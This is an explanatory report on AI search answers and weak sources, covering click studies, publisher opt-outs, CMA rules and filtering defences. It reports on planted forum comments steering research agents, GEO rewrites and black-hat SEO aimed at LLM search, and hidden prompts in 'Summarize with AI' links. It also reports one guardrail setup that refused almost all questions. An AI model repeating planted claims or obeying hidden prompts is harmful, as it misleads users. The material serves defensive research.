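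Whether written answers spread more bad claims overall depends on how many weak pages the system excludes. Using the same invented numbers, suppose there are eight questions with 1,000 searches each and one weak page per question. In a list, the eight pages reach 8 × 50 = 400 people. If the AI product drops seven of them but uses the eighth page's claim in 40% of its answers to that question, that claim alone reaches 400 people. The product therefore has to exclude more than seven in eight weak pages to do better than the list. Written answers can also spread claims from good pages further, so a laboratory's noise measurements can reach hundreds of people who would never have opened its report.

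### What the reader no longer sees

As with Shopify's lists, someone who opens a seller's page can see who published it. There may be other warning signs, such as a button for buying the purifier or, on a review site, many advertisements or a notice about commissions. An AI answer can leave out these signs and give only one sentence, "The BreezeOne is quiet enough for most bedrooms", and a small link.

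Some of these cues are poor guides anyway, because a fraudulent shop's website can look elegant and an honest tester's can look amateurish. The most useful cue is usually the publisher's stake in the claim, which an answer could preserve by adding "according to the manufacturer".

Without that attribution, readers may judge the claim by the reputation of the product that generated the answer. Someone who has had hundreds of good answers from Google has some reason to trust the next one, but many of those answers were about topics with better sources than a newly released purifier has.

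Readers who notice the links can recover some of the missing information. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of April 2025, a desktop overview highlighted up to three sources, while a phone might show none until the reader tapped "Show more". Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes later changes, including more links within the text and previews of the linked websites.

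### Fewer visits, similar satisfaction

Agarwal and Sen's experiment provides the strongest evidence on clicks because it randomly assigned who saw the overviews. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who searched with Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Participants earned a bonus for keeping a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, hid the overviews from 374 and sent the other 295 to AI Mode. In the first two groups, more than 95% noticed no change or weren't sure.

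About 42% of searches produced an overview, or would have if the extension hadn't hidden it. In these searches, people who saw the overview clicked on outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who didn't, a reduction of 38%. The overviews also raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. In searches that would not have produced an overview, the two groups clicked at almost the same rate (0.63 and 0.66), which supports the conclusion that the overviews caused the drop. After a revision in June 2026, the estimated reduction was 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

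Almost all of the loss in clicks came from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of overviews appeared. When an overview was lower down, hiding it made no difference. But Google may place overviews lower for different kinds of question, so the experiment doesn't prove that moving them down would bring the clicks back.

People searched about as often with overviews as without them and clicked on advertisements at the same rate, although these clicks were too rare to rule out a small effect. Both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Two weeks without overviews had no measurable effect on how much people trusted AI-generated information.

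Agarwal and Sen later added in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that people who visited a website stayed about as long and left immediately about as often in both groups. They consider this hard to reconcile with Google's claim that overviews send websites higher-quality visits.

The satisfaction ratings don't measure whether people found correct information. A shopper who believes a seller's false claim about a purifier's noise may be satisfied with the search until the purifier arrives.

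In AI Mode, people clicked on outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the unchanged version of Google. They also rated the experience lower, at about 3 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison as exploratory because so many people in this group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it.

### How often people check the sources

Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center studied whether people open the pages that an overview cites. They analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, which included 91,121 visits to Google results pages. Only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview led to a click on one of its cited sources. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview (26% against 16%).

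Nobody assigned these people to see overviews, so part of the difference could come from the kinds of question that trigger them. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for each person's habits and several features of the query. They also had to collect the results pages again in April, so some people may have seen a different overview than the one collected. They counted clicks only on the first three cited links.

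In Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an overview, those links get roughly 3 clicks per 100 searches, which is more than Pew found but still very few. At these rates, between 4 and 12 of the 400 people who saw the seller's claim in the earlier example would open a cited source, and they might not choose the seller's page.

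People may check chatbots' references a little more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which participants checked ChatGPT's references the most, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots whose references were less accurate. The researchers suggest that people relied on how plausible an answer sounded and treated the chatbot as an expert, but they say this needs more study.

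Extra explanation from an AI system doesn't necessarily make people better at checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for people judging the output of an AI tool that extracts data from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and an explanation written by a language model. Participants given the explanations checked quickly but trusted the tool too much and were less likely to detect its errors. A shopper reading a search answer has a different task, but a fluent explanation of why a purifier is quiet might reassure them in the same way.

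### Do summaries change people's minds?

An answer can reach many people without changing what they think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI summaries change people's views, using a randomised experiment with 2,004 people. (This is a different team from the one that audited trending searches.) Participants viewed mock search results about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers then asked participants about their attitudes to the issue, what they intended to do and their support for related policies.

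The table compares each kind of summary with no summary. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. Positive numbers mean more favourable views.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (could be chance) | −0.21 |
| Support for policies | +0.04 (could be chance) | −0.23 |

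These effects are modest. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 means there is about a 57% chance that a random person who read the benefits summary would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who read no summary. The chance would be 50% if the summary had no effect. A small shift could still matter when hundreds of millions of people read such summaries.

The separate effects on behaviour and policy were clear only for summaries about harms. But the two kinds of summary did not differ reliably in overall persuasive strength, so these results don't show that warnings work better than praise.

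A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle, but its position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on those who generally trusted AI. People choosing their first air purifier may also be more easily influenced, though the experiment did not test product recommendations.

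The study compared a page with a summary to a page without one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of losing the publisher's name or the visible signs of self-interest. To measure that, researchers could show the same claim to some people in an AI answer and to others on the seller's page. They could then add "according to the manufacturer" to some of the AI answers and see how much belief in the claim falls.

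### Could bad answers make the web worse?

Publishers and some researchers worry about a feedback loop. People who get their answer from a summary don't visit the pages behind it, so careful publishers earn less. They then produce less work or block AI search products, which leaves those products with poorer pages to summarise. Each step in this argument has less evidence behind it than the one before.

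The loss of visits is well established, at least for AI Overviews. Besides Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a study cited in Xu and colleagues' audit supports it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with versions in other languages and attributed a traffic loss of about 15% to the overviews.

Figures for whole companies are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025 and that the company cut 21% of its staff. Google didn't bring overviews to everyone in the United States until about two years into that period. The article also gives an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click on an outside website, but this includes searches with no overview.

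The loss of revenue is mostly inferred from the loss of visits. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages cited in overviews, and such pages generally need visitors to earn money. They didn't measure anyone's income, but they cite extreme cases, including the music site Stereogum, which blamed overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and a travel blog, The Planet D, which closed after losing 90% of its traffic. A survey of premium publishers by the trade group Digital Content Next found a smaller drop, with visits from Google Search down by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier.

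Some respected publishers, including the 21 that Grossman and colleagues found missing from Gemini's citations, block AI companies. But a list of the publishers that block Google-Extended doesn't show their reasons, or whether careful publishers block it more often than careless ones.

The final step, in which the remaining pages get worse and so do the answers, is still conjecture. Xu and colleagues suggest that the loss of good sources could push overviews towards user-generated content and make them less faithful to their sources. Their data give only limited support for the loss of faithfulness, because the credibility of an overview's sources had little relationship with how accurately it reported them. Worse sources might instead lead to answers that accurately report bad pages.

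Falling visits also hurt independent testers more than manufacturers, because a manufacturer still benefits if someone reads its claim in an AI answer and buys the purifier in a shop. This could plausibly increase marketing's share of the pages AI search draws on, but none of these studies has measured that effect.

### Letting publishers opt out

Until recently, publishers had only imprecise ways to keep their work out of Google's summaries. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* explains that existing controls on snippets also apply to AI Overviews. A publisher that used them to withhold its text from overviews could also lose the description beneath its link in ordinary results.

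In June 2026, Google began testing a separate control with some website owners in the UK, and it plans to offer the control worldwide. Owners can choose whether their site appears in AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features, and whether Google can use its text to help ground the answers. Google says that opting out won't affect a site's ranking elsewhere, but the site will receive no visits from the AI features. Sites are included by default, according to PPC Land.

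Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, reported that Google is putting its Top Stories carousels, which display news articles, inside AI Overviews. A news site that opts out of the overviews could also lose its place in those carousels.

Opting out may not bring back many readers either. If an independent tester withdraws its reviews, Google can still write an overview from manufacturers' pages, and that overview will appear above the tester's link. Agarwal and Sen make this argument in ProMarket and suggest more prominent source links as one alternative. They also discuss payments to publishers, but warn that large companies could negotiate better deals than small ones.

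The control's effect on readers depends on which sites use it. Answers might improve if spam sites opted out, but if mainly independent testers did, overviews could rely more on sellers, the same risk that Google-Extended creates for Gemini. It is too early for data on this.

### What regulators require

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, made an opt-out a legal requirement on 3 June 2026. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI search features and its other generative AI services. The controls must cover both training models and grounding answers, and publishers must be able to exclude a single page or a section of a site from grounding in search. Google may not lower a publisher's ordinary search ranking for using these controls.

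Google also has to give publishers data about how people interact with their content in AI features, and mark visits from those features so that publishers can judge their value. Publishers had asked for separate controls and data for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google objected to separate data, partly because people now move between the two as one experience. The CMA did not require separate controls or separate data.

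The attribution rule matters most for lost cues. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI answers, and give readers a clear way to reach it. The CMA wants readers to be able to identify sources and check their content. Google argued that the rule was unnecessary and that an earlier draft could have forced it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA then dropped the draft's test of whether a page had made a "significant contribution" to an answer, because this is technically hard to determine.

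The regulator also decided not to require Google to publish figures on how factual its answers are. It reasoned that publishing them could put Google at a disadvantage, since people would have no comparable figures for its rivals. Google must still explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure factual accuracy. A link to a seller's page could satisfy the attribution rule even if the seller's claim is false.

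The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research institute, objected in *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) that the CMA's proposed package left the causes of Google's market power untouched. Later in June, the CMA added a fair ranking requirement that also covers AI Overviews and gives businesses a way to raise concerns.

The CMA says Google has nine months from the June decision to make all the changes. Google had to provide click data by 3 December 2026. In November, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* that publishers including the Daily Mail and Trusted Reviews wanted to see those figures before trying the control.

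The European Union took a different route in 2025, when the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. The Commission has since asked publishers whether the new opt-out is any use, with replies due by 28 August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026). French daily newspapers filed a complaint with the competition authority that same month, Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported. In October, five French publishers' groups gave the EU case evidence from the first months after AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July. Fines in that case can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026).

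## Technical defences against low-quality sources

An AI search product can act against a low-quality page at any stage from indexing to the finished answer. Acting earlier leaves the language model less to assess. But if the product wrongly excludes a good page early on, the mistake is hard to correct because the model never receives that page.

### Old tricks mostly fail

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested AI search products against techniques that break search engines' rules. (This is a different team from the one that compared Google with AI systems on requests for rankings.) They collected 1,000 spam sites that had reached Google's top 50 results for a particular query, 200 for each of five techniques:

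- Semantic confusion mixes copied, legitimate text with illegal promotions.
- Redirection uses a flaw in a respected site to forward visitors to the spammer's site.
- Cloaking shows the search engine's crawler a different page from the one visitors see.
- Keyword stuffing fills a page with popular search terms.
- Link farms are networks of poor sites that link to each other.

The researchers ran each query three times through nine products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. On average, a product skipped the search 15.7% of the time. When it did search, it failed to retrieve the spam site 98.2% of the time. When it retrieved the site, it left it out of the citations 85.2% of the time. The share of attempts that got through was therefore:

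(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.0022, or about 0.2%

ChatGPT cited none of the sites, and keyword stuffing worked on no product. Perplexity and a smaller service called Komo did worst.

Much of this protection may be accidental. ChatGPT skipped the search for 75.8% of the queries, usually because it mistook the query for a statement. The test also used spam sites that had appeared in Google's results for one exact query, and such a site may easily drop out when the engine or the wording changes. Of the products' rewritten queries, 98.16% no longer brought up the spam site in Google. Rewriting a query can therefore keep out spam that no software has recognised. The test left out AI Overviews and used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

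Chen and colleagues then built 450 websites promoting invented brands and asked the products for recommendations from those sites alone. Two simple changes worked best: shortening the paragraphs and including queries that the software was likely to write. On Perplexity, sites with shorter paragraphs made up 28% of the test sites retrieved, compared with 7% for unaltered sites. Short paragraphs are a weak sign of spam because many honest publishers also use them.

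### Blocking whole sites

Blocking every site where the public can post stops an attack that relies on such sites. Zhang and colleagues, who had fooled deep-research agents with planted comments, tried this with Co-STORM by running all 176 questions with and without a block on eight domains with user-generated content.

| Measure | No block | UGC blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
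| Citations per report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Variety of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent did not run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so its reports relied on fewer sources. The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, although the measured loss in quality is tiny. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, and would barely change if a report lost a forum post by someone who had owned the product for two years.

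A reputable-domain list takes the opposite approach and admits only approved sites. It works best for subjects that well-known publishers cover, and worst for niche questions. The credibility list used to audit trending searches, for example, had no score for about 40% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. For a newly released air purifier, a reputable-domain list might exclude the best source, a small site that tested the product, and admit news sites that only reprinted the press release.

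Large sites pose a different problem, because a domain name shows who owns a site but not who wrote each page. Many of the sites that AI search products cite most accept posts from ordinary account holders, and some defunct newspapers have sold access to their sites. Chen and colleagues found that most of the products favoured high-ranking domains more than Google did. They warn that trusting such domains too much gives attackers a reason to use redirects and comments on reputable sites. A fixed blocklist has similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues note that theirs would miss hacked sites and any open forum outside its eight domains.

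### Ranking by credibility as well as relevance

A softer method keeps every page in the pool but moves doubtful ones down. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each page's match with the question by a weight for its type of source:

new score = match with the question × weight for the source type

The weights are based on judgment and range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The table applies some of them to the two air purifier pages from the earlier example, where the seller's page scored 0.98 for matching by meaning and the laboratory's scored 0.58.

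| Page | Label | Weight | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's page | Blog | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Seller's page | Unknown | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Laboratory's page | Organisation's report | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Laboratory's page | Unknown | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The laboratory ranks first only if the software classifies it as a serious organisation and does not misclassify the seller's page as an ordinary blog. A small laboratory that the software fails to identify ranks even lower.

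Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method with ten queries on a collection of 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the queries. The test also favoured the method, because the misleading documents carried accurate labels such as "AI-generated". An attacker who obtained a better label for a page would escape the penalty.

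Software can also learn to recognise text optimised for AI search. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a reranker as the first part of a two-part defence. They trained it on 36 examples to rank the original version of a page, and other useful pages, above a version rewritten with a GEO method. In the test, it ranked ten web pages for each question, one of them rewritten in this way, and passed its top five to a language model. The reranker reduced the share of GPT-5.5's answers that cited the rewritten page from 45.5% to 10.1%, and the model cited more of the other pages.

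But the rewritten pages were meant to keep the facts of the originals, so the reranker had learned to penalise a style of writing. It might also demote an honest laboratory's page that had been edited to make it easier for AI products to use. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates the underlying difficulty with a shop that claims to "sell the best and cheapest smartphones". The claim matches what people search for, which traditional SEO treats as good practice, and someone may have to check whether it is true before calling it manipulation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* adds that a strict filter against promotion could hurt small publishers that legitimately describe their own products, while a lax one rewards whoever publishes the most.

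### Counting copies once

Five pages that repeat one press release can look like five confirmations. The obvious remedy is to group the copies and show the model only one from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real news articles after inserting claims into them. The table shows the share of false claims that two small models accepted.

| How the false claim spread | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
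|---|---|---|
| No defence, all three methods | 57–67% | 56–62% |
| Copies, one shown per group | 9% | 7% |
| Reworded copies, one shown per group | 14% | 9% |
| Reworded copies with invented details, one shown per group | 34% | 25% |

The defence also made the models accept fewer true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

Software that compares wording can't catch reworded copies, so the researchers added a test that compares names. A reporter who covers an event independently usually mentions people, places or organisations that an earlier report left out, while a rewrite mostly repeats the same ones. The test was very good at telling AI rewrites from independent reports, but it recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source in the ordinary way. Invented details also made it less effective, and it can't detect websites that agree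 to publish the same lie without copying each other.

Grouping also causes errors. Of 150 pairs that the software matched as copies, 27 were different stories that shared standard text such as a login notice. Ignoring lines that appeared in at least 20 articles removed most of these false matches, but also seven genuine ones.

Another option is to keep all the pages and tell the model where each came from. Metales and colleagues did this by adding a table of the original sources, which had much the same effect as their note about a shared source. With the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted almost none of the false claims, while phi4 barely changed.

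Telling a model to count each source once can backfire when the reports are only partly dependent. If *k* reports are equally reliable, their errors follow a bell curve and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the reports are worth this many independent ones:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is the correlation between reports, five exact copies (ρ = 1) count as one independent report, five reports at ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.7, and five unconnected reports (ρ = 0) count as five. Three owners who post noise readings on the same forum may share some biases, but the second and third readings still add some information.

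Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models 2,976 artificial problems in which two sources made three reports each. The prompt stated how closely the reports depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. When the reports from each source made independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without special instructions. When told to count each source once, they followed the instruction perfectly and were typically off by about 21 percentage points as a result. The same instruction helped GPT-6 Luna a little, even though the model seldom followed it exactly. It made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were pure copies. A company would therefore have to test the instruction on its own model. On the web, it would also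 have to estimate how closely reports depend on each other, which the study's prompts stated.

Copies can also reveal who is behind a campaign. Tang and colleagues argue that filters that check one article at a time will miss paid networks, and that detection also needs signs of coordination between accounts. Platforms such as Bilibili can look for these signs more easily than AI companies can, because they hold the full history of every account.

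### Judging each page before using it

A system can also have a model assess each page before using it in an answer. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a method that gives each document a credibility score from 0 to 10. Its "ideal" test assigns 10 to every Wikipedia document and 1 to every fabricated one. This shows how the rest of the method performs when the scores are correct, but correct scores are hard to produce on the open web.

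General safety filters do little to stop AI models from repeating false claims. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) built 247 questions with five web pages each and rewrote one page per question to include a false claim, backed by invented experts and studies. Three openly available models repeated the claim in 55.7% of cases on average, with partial or hedged repetitions counting as half. IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3, which remove harmful text, lowered this rate by only 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points, and the 1.7-point drop could be due to chance. Both filters check for material such as threats or abuse, which a polite article with a false statistic doesn't contain.

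Zheng and colleagues then trained a small filter on pairs of rewrites, one faithful to the original page and one distorted. The filter cut the rate from 55.7% to 29.2%. When no page was distorted, it removed 2.3% of passages, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. It was less effective when a different model wrote the false pages from new instructions, cutting the rate from 50.6% to 34.4%. The researchers did not test it against someone who knew about the filter and wrote pages to evade it.

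The second part of Li and colleagues' defence is a set of written rules that the answering model receives along with the pages. The rules sort pages into three groups:

| Decision | What the model may do with the page |
|---|---|
| Keep | Use it as normal evidence |
| Suspicious | Use it only as a fallback or secondary source |
| Filter | Leave it out of the answer |

A language model revised the rules after each batch of practice cases, comparing cases in which the defence had worked with those in which it had missed a rewritten page or rejected a useful one. Some rules describe warning signs, while others protect good pages that share those signs. The answering model needs no retraining, and rules developed with one model worked well with other models.

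Together, the reranker and the rules reduced the share of answers citing the rewritten page from 50.3% to 6.2%, averaged over five models. A fixed warning about manipulative sources reduced it only to 47.0%.

Li and colleagues checked for false positives by counting citations to the unaltered pages, as a percentage of the number when no page had been rewritten. The average rose from 87.8% without the defence to 94.1% with it. For GPT-5.5, however, it fell from 89.7% to 86.7%, and to 78.0% when the researchers used the rules without the reranker. Answer quality hardly changed on average, though GPT-5.5's answers became slightly worse. The measure can rise even when the system wrongly rejects an unaltered page, if it cites the others more often.

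Tests of a page's wording take less computation but don't work well. One measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, and can catch the garbled text that some automated attacks produce. But Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum extracts containing planted promotions with 300 ordinary ones and found that the planted text was more fluent. A filter that removed odd-sounding text would therefore discard honest posts and keep the promotions. Having a language model check every retrieved page would add 33–61% to the number of model calls, or 7–11% if it checked only user-generated pages. The researchers did not measure how many planted comments this would catch.

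### How many good pages a filter loses

A filter that makes few mistakes can still remove many good pages, because there are usually more good pages than bad ones to make mistakes about. The trade-off is:

good pages lost per bad page removed = (share of good pages × false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of bad pages × hit rate)

In a pool of 1,000 pages, 10% of them bad, a hypothetical filter that catches 80% of bad pages and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would remove 80 of the 100 bad pages and 45 of the 900 good ones. It would therefore lose 45 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.56 good pages for each bad page removed. The table compares this filter with a less precise one and with a real perplexity filter that Li and colleagues tested. Exactly 10% of the pages in their test were rewritten, and those pages count as bad here.

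| Filter | Bad pages flagged | Good pages flagged | Good pages lost per bad one | Bad share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 5% false alarms | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.56 | 2.3% |
| Invented, 20% false alarms | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 2.25 | 2.7% |
| Real perplexity filter | 15 of 616 | 252 of 5,544 | 16.8 | 10.2% |

The real filter wrongly flags 4.5% of good pages but catches only 2.4% of bad ones, so removing everything it flagged would leave a slightly higher proportion of bad pages in the pool.

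The result also depends on how common bad pages are. If only 1% of the pool were bad, the first filter would remove 8 bad pages and about 50 good ones. A threshold that works for questions about liver supplements could be far too strict for questions about history if bad pages are rarer there.

A filter that removes only a few good pages can still do harm if one of them is the only laboratory test that contradicts a seller's false claim. Zheng and colleagues think this happened when they used Granite Guardian with Llama 4, where 74 answers got worse and 57 got better. But the filter removed only about 17 of some 2,780 passages, so random variation between runs probably explains most of the changes.

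### Requiring independent support

Another approach compares the pages with each other. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a method for web search in which a language model first answers the question from each page separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, using the search ranking to break ties, and writes the final answer from those pages.

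For the eight BreezeOne pages, the method would need eight separate answers and 28 comparisons. Five answers would be that the purifier is quiet enough for a bedroom, and three that it isn't. The five pages that repeat the press release would form the largest consistent group, so the system would throw out both independent tests. If it merged the copies first, the other three pages would form the larger group. The reliability of corroboration therefore depends on how well the system removes copies beforehand.

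GRADA, another method that uses the relationships between documents, reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*. However, any rule that favours agreement can work against a good source that is ahead of the rest. For example, when one tester is the first to discover that a purifier leaks ozone, no other pages would support the warning, and the system could discard it as an outlier.

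### Checking the finished answer

Some systems check the answer after the model has written it. Zheng and colleagues tested a check from NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's set of safety tools, in which the model reviews its own draft and refuses to answer if the retrieved passages don't support it. With Qwen 3.5, the check blocked 8 of the 247 answers when a page contained a false claim and 12 when none did. With Llama 4, it refused 98.4% of questions even when every page was untouched, so the rate of repeated false claims fell close to zero only because the product answered very few questions.

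Even a well-behaved version of this check would catch only misreported pages, not false claims copied faithfully from bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of tampering in finished reports. They compared each affected report with one that the same agent had written on the same question without the planted text. The paired reports were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic. This is unsurprising, because the attack usually adds only one or two recommendations to an otherwise normal report. Detection would be even harder in a working product, which has no clean version for comparison.

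### Declining to answer, or admitting that evidence is thin

When the only pages on a subject are poor, the safest answer may be that there is no good evidence. Metales and colleagues tested this option by repeating part of their experiment with false claims about invented people and letting the models answer "unsure" as well as "true" or "false".

| Evidence for the false claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro: true | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unsure | phi4: true | phi4: unsure |
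|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 11% | 89% | 33% | 68% |
| Three identical copies | 59% | 41% | 96% | 4% |

When the models read a single report, the option to express doubt helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal, since it had accepted 64% of the false claims when it had to choose between true and false. The option did not help phi4, which had accepted 21%. Three copies of the report removed much of Gemini's caution and nearly all of phi4's, and Gemini accepted every false claim when it saw three differently worded reports. Even if a model can express doubt, software still needs to merge the copies first, or the repetition will make the model less likely to do so.

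Refusing outright also leaves many honest questions unanswered, because only one source covers their subject. An answer can often include the information and state its limits, as in "The only noise figure available for the BreezeOne, 19 decibels, comes from its manufacturer." The shopper can then decide how far to trust the number.

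## Platform rules and laws on covert promotion

Filters deal with pages that someone has already published. Platform rules and laws are meant to discourage people from publishing such pages, by threatening lost rankings, fines or lawsuits. Most of these rules are designed for pages that people read themselves, so they fit poorly when a language model reads the page for them.

### Google's wider definition of spam

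On 15 May 2026, the day it published its guide for website owners, Google extended its definition of spam to AI answers. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares the two versions. The old one covered "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The new one refers to "featuring content prominently" and adds a second example, "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google presented the change as a clarification of existing rules.

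Google lists more than a dozen practices in its spam policies. Several match the ways that weak pages get into AI answers:

| Practice | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scaled content abuse | Many pages that add little or nothing for users |
| Doorway abuse | Near-identical sites or pages for similar searches, all leading to one place |
| Expired domain abuse | Affiliate content on a site that once belonged to a government agency |
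| Site reputation policy | A medical site hosting another company's "best casinos" page to help it rank |
| Link spam | Sending someone a product in return for an article with a link |

Google also says in its guide that making a separate page for every fan-out query counts as scaled content abuse if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Google therefore has to infer the publisher's aim. Hundreds of near-identical purifier pages make the aim fairly obvious, but a single list in which a company ranks itself first doesn't clearly fit any of these practices.

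Google's rule on paid links protects its search rankings more than it protects readers. Google accepts paid links if the page's code marks them as sponsored or as links for search engines to ignore. A language model can therefore repeat the praise in a sponsored article that complies with the rule.

Google finds violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. A site may then rank lower or disappear from the results. A site that disappears should also be absent from AI Overviews, because they only include pages eligible for ordinary results. The effect of a lower rank is harder to predict, since overviews often cite sites from outside the first page of results.

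Penalties under the site reputation policy also depend on the searcher's location. Outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Google may issue a manual action against the "best casinos" page. Inside the EEA, it may instead rank the page on its own merits, separately from the medical site.

### Spam updates since the change

Google periodically improves its automated systems through what it calls spam updates. The first update after the new definition ran worldwide from 24 to 26 June, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026). SEO Sherpa's *Google’s June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* reported that Google described it as a normal update and named no particular target. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) records another from 18 to 21 August.

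There is little evidence of how these updates affected AI answers. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* describes four anonymous sites that lost visibility in August. One, which combined automatically assembled pages with AI-written text, stopped ranking for more than 200,000 queries. Another, built automatically from Amazon product data and affiliate links, stopped ranking for over 14,000. The search consultant who wrote it says such sites can also disappear from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and from ChatGPT when it draws on Google's results. That is plausible, but the figures cover only ordinary search. The consultant also chose sites that had lost visibility, so these cases don't show how much spam survived.

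In Ray's newer data on AI answers to 100 business-software queries, companies that ranked themselves first in their own lists were missing from the recommendations in 83% of the answers that cited those lists (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). The spam updates could have contributed, but so could a separate change in how Google picks recommendations. A better test would take the sites that an update penalised and count their AI citations before and after it.

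### One comment on a large forum

A site-wide penalty works against a spammer who owns the site, but not against someone who leaves a comment on Reddit. Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of the user-generated pages that Zhang and colleagues' three research agents retrieved. If Google demoted all of Reddit to stop one planted comment, it would also demote years of honest advice. Removing only the affected thread would still discard what everyone else wrote there, and the seller could post the same 13 words in another thread.

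Google's site reputation policy explicitly excludes forums and comment sections. Its link rule covers forum comments with links designed to affect rankings, but a comment can influence a language model just by naming a product. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, drew on a Cornell Tech paper to argue that manipulation is difficult to stop at its source.

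Google therefore depends on the companies that host these posts. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that Google expanded its advice to them in October. It now recommends that platforms keep pages out of search indexes if they are intended only for people who have the link. It also suggests alerts for when the number of new public pages rises suddenly, or when a few users create a large share of them. These alerts could expose mass publishing, but a single comment on an old thread would not trigger them.

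Google's penalties apply only to Google's own results. A site that disappears from Google can still reach Copilot through Bing, or ChatGPT through OpenAI's own index. According to Wen and colleagues, Microsoft reported in February 2026 that some "Summarize with AI" links contained hidden prompts meant to make assistants recommend particular companies. Clicking such a link sends the prompt directly to the assistant, so removing bad pages from search results wouldn't stop this kind of manipulation.

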